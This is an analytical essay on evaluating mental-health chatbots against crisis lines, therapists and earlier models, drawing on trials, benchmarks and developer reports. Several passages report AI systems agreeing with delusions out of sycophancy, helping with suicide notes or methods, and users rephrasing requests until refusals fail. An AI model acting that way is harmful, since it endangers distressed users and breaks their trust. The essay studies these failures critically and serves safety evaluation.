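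According to *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, a safety plan has six parts: the person's own warning signs, things to do alone as a distraction, people and places that distract, friends and family to ask for help, professionals to contact, and ways to make the surroundings safer. An assistant could help someone write all six, but making the surroundings safer often needs another person in the room. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) reports that safety planning combined with follow-up phone calls was associated with about 45% less suicidal behaviour, but the underlying study didn't randomise patients, and the calls may have mattered as much as the plan.

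Crisis workers, like the lay counsellors in Zimbabwe and India, have a team supporting them. *CARE* (2026) describes Sahar, an Israeli service that handles more than 50,000 online chats a year. Its volunteers are over 24, and licensed clinicians train them. Therapists on each shift monitor the chats and advise the volunteers. After every chat, the volunteer writes a summary and grades the person's suicide risk on three levels.

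It matters which crisis line the AI is supposed to match. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* explains that Samaritans volunteers in the UK listen without steering the caller. Centres on 988, the US national line, have to assess suicide risk. An assistant that walks everyone through a safety plan would be doing something Samaritans deliberately avoids, and *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* found that such plans don't suit every 988 caller either.

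Most calls to crisis lines are not emergencies. *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing* reports that, during the shifts studied, suicide came up in 56.5% of calls and was imminent in 1%. Callers more often wanted to talk mainly about family and relationships. An assistant could therefore do as well as a crisis line in 99 calls out of 100 and still fail in the one where the danger is greatest.

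### What the monitors heard

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. In the most revealing ones, observers listened silently to real calls. Brian Mishara and colleagues monitored 1,431 calls to a US network in 2003 and 2004. Helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers whether they were thinking about suicide, and 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards, for example because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and end their life. In two cases, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

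Some of those callers surely called about something other than suicide, but a helper can't know that without asking. An AI that asked 60% of people about suicide would have done better than this network on that measure, but few people would consider it safe.

Later figures are somewhat better. In 2014 another team monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines. Centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, and the others did so in 52%. Even the network centres asked about past attempts in only 27% of calls.

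Crisis line helpers seem to do better with experience. In the 1,206 calls to Quebec suicide prevention centres that Mishara's team studied, callers' suicidal urgency fell in 16%, rose in 7.8% and stayed the same in 76%. It rose in 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with more than 140 hours on the phones, compared with 12.2% for less experienced helpers. Matching a crisis worker is therefore a vague standard unless it specifies the worker's experience.

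Madelyn Gould and her colleagues asked callers themselves how they were doing. In one of their studies, of 1,617 callers to US hotlines, distress and hopelessness fell during the call and had fallen further by a follow-up about two weeks later. The researchers reached only about half of the callers for the follow-up, and 11.7% of those reported suicidal thoughts since calling.

A crisis chat is a closer comparison for a text-based AI than a phone call is, but there is less evidence on chats, and it is less favorable. In the review's only study that looked solely at crisis chats, 20.2% of the 526 users appeared to feel better by the end and 33.1% did not. Nearly two-thirds of the records had no usable information on whether suicidal feelings had changed.

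Most newer studies are about phone calls too. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of phone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. The studies measured distress in such different ways that their results are hard to combine.

Use of the US crisis line has grown considerably since it switched to the number 988. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* counts 16.3 million contacts between July 2022 and December 2024, 70% of them calls, and estimates that 1.6% of the population used the line in 2024. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that centres in Nevada answered an average of 81.2% of calls between January and November 2025, and that 11.3% of callers hung up or lost the connection before anyone answered. That is roughly 4,800 of 42,268 calls,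 though some of those people will have called again. Most of the calls that were neither answered in Nevada nor abandoned probably went to backup centres elsewhere. An AI assistant has an advantage here because it has no queue.

### Why nobody knows how much the lines help

People call a crisis line at their worst moment, so many would feel somewhat better an hour or a week later through regression to the mean alone, regardless of who answered. Those who answer follow-up surveys may also be the ones doing well. In Quebec, the one-week follow-up covered 8.7% of the original sample. Many studies excluded callers at imminent risk.

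Comparing callers with the general population is also misleading. In Hong Kong, older people who had used a telephone helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of the general older population. Hoffberg and colleagues rightly don't attribute the higher rate to the helpline, because people who use one are at higher risk to begin with.

Only two of the 33 studies were randomised trials, and neither compared having a crisis line with having none. One offered several programmes to the families and friends of suicidal men. In the other, Gould's team randomised the order in which crisis centres received a suicide intervention course called ASIST, then monitored 1,507 calls. The odds that callers became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high with ASIST-trained counsellors as with those who hadn't taken the course. This is the best evidence that what counsellors say affects callers,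 since training the counsellors made a difference. But the monitors rated callers only during the call, and the trained counsellors were no more likely to ask about plans or previous attempts.

A trial that turned suicidal callers away would be unethical. It would also have to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 callers would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and that the line prevents a quarter of those deaths. The trial would need about 220,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this, and it would have to trace callers who never gave their names.

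The FDA's method for setting a non-inferiority margin starts from an estimate of how much the established treatment outperforms a placebo, and no such estimate exists for crisis lines. Without one, researchers have no sound way yet to test whether an AI is "no worse" than a crisis line at keeping people alive, though they can test whether it asks the right questions as often as a crisis worker does.

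### A chatbot against a nurse hotline

*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial in Hong Kong that sounds like the missing comparison. The researchers recruited 124 parents through kindergartens and primary schools and randomised them to a chatbot or a nurse hotline. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the questionnaires before and after, but only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did.

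| Average score | Chatbot before | Chatbot after | Hotline before | Hotline after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 5.13 | 3.68 | 5.46 | 4.76 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 4.74 | 3.40 | 4.37 | 4.05 |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and the paper concludes that the chatbot was "comparable" to the hotline. A non-significant difference doesn't show equality, but the statistics are the smaller problem here. After adjustment for starting scores, the chatbot group finished 0.90 points lower on depression, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from 2.24 points better to 0.43 worse. A loss of 0.43 points is only 0.08 standard deviations, so if the result is taken at face value, the chatbot would pass even with a strict margin of 0.10.

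The numbers don't support that conclusion because 21 people, a third of the hotline group, are missing from them. If those people improved by an average of 2.9 points, the two groups improved equally. If they improved by more, the chatbot group improved less. The chatbot users also usually needed more than one reminder before they answered the second questionnaire, so their symptoms had more time to change on their own.

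Because the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, people who fill it in straight after a conversation are mostly describing the days before it. Many also had few symptoms to improve, since 60 of the 103 people who finished had started with a depression score of 4 or less. The hotline users' scores did not clearly change, so the trial provides no evidence that the hotline relieved symptoms, and an AI assistant with comparable results may have no effect on them.

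Because symptoms fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the hotline group, the paper suggests that the chatbot reduced symptoms "compared to the nurse hotline". Testing that claim requires comparing the two groups directly, and that comparison found no significant difference.

We could learn little about crisis lines from even a flawless version of this trial. The participants were parents who had answered a school's invitation, not people who had called for help in despair. The chatbot drew on a database of COVID-19 vaccination information, government regulations and healthcare procedures. When the study team found that participants had serious mental health problems, it followed up by phone and encouraged them to seek care. People therefore did the work most like a crisis line's, and the comparison did not include it.

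### Marking replies to suicidal statements

Other researchers have given AI models a test designed for people, the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2). It presents 24 remarks by a distressed person, each with two possible replies from a helper. The test-taker rates every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total difference between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better.

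McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, tested three models in mid-2024 and collected scores from earlier studies of people. MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety* later tested nine models, repeating the test under different instructions and settings. Some of the scores:

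| Test-taker | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, best configuration | 19.5 |
| Expert panel baseline | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US counsellors after suicide training | 41.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced crisis-line volunteers, Belgium | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US counsellors before training | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, worst configuration | 84.0 |

By this measure, two of the three 2024 models already did better than experienced crisis-line volunteers. The result is real but narrow. McBain and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a good reply may not produce one, and producing good replies is the volunteers' main skill.

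The score also depends on how researchers run the test. More detailed instructions lowered the models' average from 50.2 to 41.0, an improvement about two-thirds as large as the US counsellors got from training. Someone typing a desperate message doesn't supply such instructions. All nine models were also too lenient towards replies that the experts considered inappropriate, which is worrying because a model that can't identify what is wrong with a bad reply may well write one. The test is also now too easy for the best models, since 19.5 is better than the experts' own baseline.

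Tests of whole conversations are harder. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in 200 simulated conversations each, of up to 20 turns. Most involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and the risk could emerge gradually. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement and 79.9 on risk exploration, which means finding out more about the danger and about what protects the person. Risk exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score for the two measures, 96.1.

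So models differ most in whether they ask, which is also where Mishara's monitors found human helpers weakest. K-Bench can't show that the best models now outperform crisis workers, because no crisis worker took the test. GPT-4o played the distressed person and also marked the replies. Its marks matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but when two clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk in the same conversation, they agreed only 65.7% of the time.

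Two companies have published tests with more mixed results. GeekWire reports that mpathic's evaluators found GPT-5.2 best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to how a clinician would respond. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* records critical failures in 18% of GPT-6 Astra's 50 replies and none for Grok 4.7. Those 50 replies cover only five single-message scenarios, so one badly handled scenario could account for all the failures. Newer models evidently aren't always safer, but five scenarios are too few to rank them.

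### What happens after the AI gives the number?

Giving a hotline number helps only if the person uses it or gets something else from the reply.

Chatbots sometimes omit the crisis line's number or give the wrong one. In the simulated conversations of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), 12.2% of ratings indicated a high potential for harm because the chatbot gave no specific, valid crisis service that was open around the clock. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988.

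More often, people have a valid number and don't use it. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention line. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, report that 70% of them score in the severe range and fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line.

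Van der Burgt's team tried to persuade 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts, who had little intention of contacting a helpline, to get in touch with one. At random, half saw a message tailored to their reason for not calling, and half saw the usual advice. The most common reason was thinking their problems weren't serious enough. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the control group clicked a direct link to the helpline, so the tailored message made no clear difference. If nobody who left early clicked, the shares fall to about 20% and 24%.

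Yet even these reluctant people clicked the link far more often than visitors normally go to the contact page, though a click doesn't mean they went on to talk to anyone. People who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to act. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", which suggests that making contact easy may matter more than finding the right words.

Koko, a peer-support app, is closer to an AI assistant, because its software picks out worrying posts and automatically replies with referrals to crisis services. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users whose posts it had flagged. Only 21.8% of those asked said they were "very likely" to use the services. Some users also got short messages that corrected common fears, such as that calling a hotline always brings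 the police. Use of crisis services was 23% higher in that group, but this figure covers only the 41.3% of users who answered a follow-up some hours later. Morris co-founded Koko.

If 100 people in crisis see a crisis line's number, roughly 10 to 35 will try it. If 11% of those give up before anyone answers, as in Nevada, between 9 and 31 will speak to someone. This estimate mixes countries and counts clicks as attempts, so it is probably too high. Still, it shows that an assistant that only gives the number is no substitute for the line.

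Some people have reasons not to call a crisis line when given its number. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 49 of 74 participants had never called one, and the most common reason for not planning to call was the belief that it wouldn't help. Those who had called rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average. The sample is small, but a better-worded referral may achieve little for these people.

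Referrals by people seem to work better. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* reports that 48.6% of surveyed users of krisenchat, a crisis chat for young people, contacted the service or person their counsellor had recommended. In one of Gould's studies, 41.9% of callers followed up on a referral to health care. The highest figures come from the US Veterans Crisis Line, which can refer callers within its own health system. Among referred callers whom researchers could trace, 71% of those new to the system and 91% of existing patients came in for care within a week. These groups differ too much from Koko's users for a direct comparison, and people who have already called a line are more willing to seek help. But referring someone to a named clinic that is expecting them is also different from showing them a phone number on a screen.

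So it matters what the assistant does after giving the number. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises* tested six models and found that few invited the person to keep talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one model became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of risk grew stronger. A crisis worker would do the opposite. One argument for stopping is that a long, comforting chat might keep someone from calling a service that can send help. But most people shown a number don't call it, and the assistant's reply may be the only one they get.

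Researchers could test this without turning anyone away from a crisis line. They could randomise people who tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts to get the line's number alone, the number plus a continued conversation, or a button that connects them directly to a human counsellor. The first group would lose nothing, because they would get only a number today. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people who contact the line, the trial would need about 1,100 people per group, or 2,600 if only 41% answered the follow-up. Koko's software flagged 1,580 people among those who joined in six weeks of 2017, and today's assistants have far more users. The trial should also ask people how distressed they are an hour later, because a conversation could help people who never call the line, but it could also soothe people who should have called.

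## What can a comparison say about safety?

A trial can show that a chatbot relieves depression but reveal almost nothing about serious harm, because events such as suicide attempts are too rare for it to measure.

Suppose that 300 people use a chatbot for two months and nobody attempts suicide. If the true rate of attempts were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The trial therefore rules out rates much above 1 in 100, but a rate of 1 in 200 would still be quite compatible with the result. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after no events in n people is about 3/n:

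| People followed, with no events | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 106 (the size of the Therabot group) | 1 in 35 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000 people for an assistant with a billion users.

It takes more people still to show that a chatbot makes a rare event more common. For an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000, a trial needs:

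n per group = 7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

If a chatbot doubled the event rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000, 55% of trials with 300 people per group would have no events among its users. Pooling 20 trials with 150 people per group would supply only an eighth of the people needed to detect this increase, and would mix safe chatbots with dangerous ones.

Trials also usually exclude people at serious risk of suicide, as the Friendship Bench and SUMMIT trials did. It would be wrong to leave these people on a waitlist, but excluding them means the results apply to the people least likely to come to harm. Supervision limits the results further, because staff read Therabot's replies and nobody does this for someone using ChatGPT at home. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that earlier reviews mostly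 cover this kind of structured use, while much of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose assistants on their own.

### People also get worse without treatment

*Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* reports a trial in which 13 of the 100 people who used an online gratitude programme became reliably more depressed, as did 22 of the 98 people on the waitlist. Without the waitlist figure, the 13 cases would seem like a good reason to withdraw the programme. The difference between the groups could be chance, but the trial gives no reason to think that the programme made people worse.

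Larger analyses also find that fewer people get worse in treatment than in control groups. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies by Cuijpers and colleagues, found that 6% of young people deteriorated in therapy, compared with 13% in control groups. For online CBT without a therapist, which is closer to a chatbot, *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* found that the odds of deterioration were 0.62 times those in control groups (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.83). If 10% of people in control groups got worse, about 6.4% of people using online CBT would.

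Deterioration rates depend heavily on how "worse" is defined. The 6% counts only young people whose scores worsened by more than measurement error could easily explain. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, a reply to the meta-analysis, estimates that 19% in therapy and 36% in control groups became more depressed by any amount, after removing measurement error. Therapy's rate is about half the control rate by either definition, but if one chatbot had a rate of 6% and another 19%, it would be a mistake to compare them without checking how each was counted.

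Many of these control groups were probably waitlists, which may make treatment look more protective than it is.

Unlike suicide attempts, deterioration is common enough for ordinary trials to measure. A trial needs about 270 people per group to distinguish a 6% deterioration rate from a 13% rate. According to *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, only three of 19 depression studies reported deterioration, and dropouts could change the result in two of those. In one, 3% of the people who finished the programme deteriorated, compared with 8% of the control group. Counting the programme's dropouts as worse raised the 3% to 12.1%. It is unrealistic to assume either that all of them got worse or that none did. Dropout is a bigger problem for a chatbot like ChatMind, which lost at least a third of its group.

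A low deterioration rate can also hide harm caused by the treatment. Suppose 130 of 1,000 people would get worse without help. A chatbot prevents 75 of those cases but pushes 5 other people, who would have been fine, into a crisis. The trial then records 60 cases with the chatbot and 130 without it. The chatbot does far more good than harm, but those totals don't show that it harmed 5 people.

### How many crises should we expect?

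The best-known figures on crises among an assistant's users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If the shares haven't changed, at least 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and at least 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

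These figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal or psychotic, because any billion people will include many who already are. They are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because software that detects something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the software catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995, it will report 7 in 10,000, and nearly half of those will be false alarms.

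Deaths are easier to define but just as hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant has a billion users and 10 in 100,000 of them die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. About 100,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the assistant had no effect, and many of them would have written to it in their last weeks. The total would be 105,000 if the assistant caused 5,000 more deaths and 95,000 if it prevented 5,000. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know how many deaths to expect without the assistant's effect to within a few per cent.

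That number can't come from the general population. People who use AI for emotional support are younger than average, and those who confide in it about suicide are presumably at much higher risk, like the older helpline users in Hong Kong. Researchers would need to compare them with equally distressed people who don't use AI, but little is known about who those people are. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of chatbot use among psychiatric patients are largely absent. Panellists quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* agreed that chatbots are probably harming people, but that nobody can measure how much.

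The companies could run better comparisons than anyone else. A developer adding a safeguard could switch it on for a random half of users first and compare the two halves. Most university teams could not recruit the 47,000 people such a comparison needs, but that is only about 3% of the 1.5 million who may show signs of suicidal planning in a week. The company would still have to find out what happened to people after they closed the app, through surveys or health records that users agreed to share. The experiment would also measure only the effect of the safeguard, not that of having an assistant at all.

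### When "people come to harm anyway" is a bad excuse

A company could misuse such comparisons by pointing out that many people who never used its assistant also die by suicide, and that its own users die no more often than expected. Both statements could be true even if the assistant encourages some users to kill themselves.

Suppose that 100 people in a large group of distressed users would have died without the assistant. It saves 25 of them, but its encouragement leads to 5 other deaths, so 80 people die. That is 20 fewer deaths than with no assistant, but 5 more than if the assistant didn't give that encouragement. The comparison with no assistant helps decide whether to switch the assistant off, and the comparison with the same assistant without this fault helps decide whether to fix it. A developer who answers a complaint about the fault by citing the 20 lives saved has used the wrong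 baseline.

A single transcript can show, without a clinical trial, that an assistant gave a suicidal person a suicide method. Diel and colleagues rightly caution that press reports and unproven allegations in lawsuits can't establish that a chatbot caused a death, or how often chatbots do so. But a developer can tell that the reply was wrong without knowing whether the person would otherwise have lived.

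Fixes can also have drawbacks. An assistant that ended every conversation at the first mention of death would probably lose most of the 25 people it had been saving. Researchers should therefore test the repaired version against the old one on helpfulness as well as safety. OpenAI did a little of this testing in 2026 for its "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but the reactions of people in distress matter most.

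### Safer than the last model

Developers mostly measure safety against their own earlier models. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5, made with help from more than 170 clinicians, had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. That claim rests on real conversations. OpenAI also had clinicians rate replies to difficult messages and used software to grade more than 1,000 test conversations on each topic:

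| Topic | Real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer bad replies | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% acceptable |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% acceptable |
| Emotional reliance | 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% acceptable |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the company's own measures showed. They may have been stricter, but they were also comparing the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so the two results don't measure the same change. A relative reduction also doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If clinicians had objected to half of GPT-4o's replies, a 39% reduction would leave them objecting to about 30% of the new model's, compared with about 6% if they had objected to one in ten.

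The automated scores measure how often replies follow OpenAI's written guidelines. Clinicians helped shape those guidelines, but clinicians judging whether a reply was acceptable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that 92% of replies would satisfy every clinician.

Part of the jump in the automated scores may be regression to the mean. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Two equally safe models could each fail on 10% of messages, with no link between which ones they fail on. If a tester collected 1,000 messages that the old model failed on, the old model would score 0% on them and the new one about 90%, although it is no safer. The real effect is surely smaller, because related models share many weaknesses and August's GPT-5 passed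 some of the cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recognises the problem in another setting, saying that older models' low scores on a set of hostile prompts are to be expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

The drop in bad replies in real conversations doesn't have this flaw, so it is better evidence that the update helped. But Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses that found risks of harm in the updated model.

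### What the newer model reports compare

In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every safety test, and better on all six tests for users under 18, which cover topics including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI warns that scores in different reports generally aren't comparable, because its policies, test cases and grading software change. Readers therefore can't add up the gains since August 2025 to work out how much safer ChatGPT has become.

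MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released later that month, uses a different baseline, a standard that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. The benchmark covers everyday stress and relationship troubles as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, includes results on this benchmark and on conversations with simulated users. A fixed set of test cases makes it possible to compare models from different years and companies, as long as developers don't train their models on it.

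Anthropic also uses earlier models as its baseline, and its results have been less consistently positive. Claude Opus 5 did about as well on user wellbeing as Claude Opus 4.8, but its replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results against Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that some replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm got worse.

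Yet Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score of the 33 models in K-Bench, the test of simulated crisis conversations. Both results can be right, because a model can do worse than its predecessor on some conversations and still beat its competitors on others. A company that wanted good publicity would quote only the comparison with competitors.

Anthropic says it largely dealt with the decline by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its Claude app adds to every conversation. The company usually tests its models on suicide and self-harm without those instructions, to see how the model itself behaves. A start-up that builds a therapy chatbot on Claude writes its own instructions, so it doesn't automatically get Anthropic's fix.

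Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the most extensive independent comparison in August 2026. It covered 77 model versions from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Software simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

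This is strong evidence that models have improved, because Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users and the models' developers didn't choose the questions. But many of those users were deliberately difficult cases, so 36% isn't the rate at which models reinforce real users' delusions. Transluce could test the oldest models only through the interface for software developers, and they may have behaved differently in the apps. For newer models, it found that the apps were generally no safer than that interface, apart from displaying crisis-resource banners.

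An improvement over an older model also can't show that the new one is safer than a friend, a counsellor or no assistant, because the older model may have been much worse than any of them. Halving GPT-4o's rate of reinforcing delusions would still leave the rate at 35% or more. None of the tests described here had a human comparison group, although clinicians could respond to the same simulated users.

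Helpfulness is also a poor guide to safety. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations about many parts of life. Emotional support was a common strength. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart on helpful behaviour, but 38.6 points apart on avoiding harmful behaviour. Someone choosing between two equally supportive assistants could therefore easily pick the more dangerous one.

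### Harms that human helpers rarely cause

Human comparisons work less well for harms that a human helper could hardly cause. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on chatbots and mental health. They drew up a list of 22 types of harm from 32 articles that discuss the subject without collecting data. Nine of those 32 warn about people who are suicidal or severely ill, nine about emotional dependence, five about manipulation, and one about damage to a patient's relationship with a therapist. These counts show which harms researchers worry about, but not how often those harms occur.

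Many of the 22 have obvious human equivalents. Therapists can be biased, give bad advice or break a confidence, and a fair test would count how often therapists and chatbots do so. Others don't fit this approach. A counsellor who is asked for a method of self-harm will refuse and start to worry about the person asking. A chatbot user can rephrase the request fifty times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the fifty would succeed about 40% of the time. The usual figure, failures per reply, would make this chatbot look 99% safe. OpenAI uses a better measure in tests where an attacker keeps trying to get around a model's refusals. The model passes only if it resists every attempt.

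Constant availability is the assistant's main advantage over a friend, but it can also do harm. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask forty times in a night whether she locked the door. Her sister would lose patience by the fifth call, and a therapist would explain why more reassurance keeps the fear going. An assistant could answer kindly every time, and a judge who read only one answer might give it full marks. Researchers have to read whole conversations to catch this problem. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that examined whole conversations with nine chatbots. Some of the simulated users had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the study found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns as a conversation goes on. However, the conversations stopped after ten turns,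 and a habit of seeking reassurance can build up over months.

Dependence is even harder to judge from a conversation. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users may have a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Diel and colleagues found that problematic use, with signs of dependence or withdrawal from other people, is associated with mental health symptoms. But this may be because lonely and unhappy people use chatbots more. In the Israeli trial, lonelier students used Kai more and also got more relief from anxiety. A survey of those students might have linked heavy use to loneliness even though the chatbot was helping them.

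Clinicians worry most that assistants will agree with delusions. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested GPT-4o and other models against accepted standards of good therapy. The models' responses showed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a man believes that his neighbours are sending him signals, a friend may agree with him, but other people in his life will probably object. An assistant can agree with him in private for hours and help him interpret the signals.

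Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models did no better, and doubted that existing safety methods would solve the problem. Transluce's results show that the finding no longer holds for delusions, although 36% for the worst of the newest models is still high. Moore and colleagues also objected that a therapeutic relationship needs a person with an identity and something at stake, which is an argument against calling an assistant a therapist, whatever its failure rate.

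In the remaining failures, the assistant often treats a crisis as a task. Transluce found that recent models will still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggest the user is writing about themselves, and occasionally with farewell notes. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (2026), "Models aren't great at detecting that." A friend asked to improve the wording of a goodbye letter would presumably stop and ask what was going on.

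Human counsellors' mistakes are also scattered, whereas a fault in an assistant can affect all its clients at once. If 10,000 counsellors see 100 clients each, and 1% of the counsellors handle veiled hints of suicide badly, 10,000 of the million clients are at risk. If an assistant sees the same million clients, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing the same fault, the average number at risk is again 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. A trial completed before the faulty update would not detect the fault.

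This uniformity also makes faults quicker to fix. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, whereas 100 counsellors would have to be located and retrained. But each update makes earlier safety results less relevant, and a trial that follows people for months may end after its model has been replaced. Developers will therefore have to rely mainly on simulated conversations, which they can rerun for every version. Those tests find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. Transluce, for example, identified the problem with creative writing only after its evaluation had begun.

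## Which baseline fits which claim?

A company that says its chatbot helps people should compare it with whatever those people would have done without it. If the company says the chatbot can replace a therapist, it has to test the chatbot against therapists. Claims about safety also need fixed limits, because a chatbot can do better than the alternatives and still do things that nobody should accept.

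People who build, study and regulate these products disagree about which standard should come first. On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The official minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record most of the main arguments.

### What would this person otherwise have had?

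On one view, an assistant is worth having if it leaves users better off than they would be without it. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, told the committee that unmet need is driving people to generative AI, and that well-designed models can help them at low risk. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reviews digital health products for insurers and employers, said that digital tools help most when people aren't receiving other care. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team cautioned against expecting perfection. He compared chatbots to self-driving cars, which are judged against human performance.

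Hull and Jacobson have products to defend, but the argument is good regardless. If a woman has no therapist, can't afford one and has nobody to call, a chatbot that makes her a little less depressed has helped her, even if a psychologist would have helped her more.

The comparison with cars works less well. A self-driving car replaces a human driver on nearly every trip, so the human driver is the alternative, but a chatbot often doesn't replace anyone.

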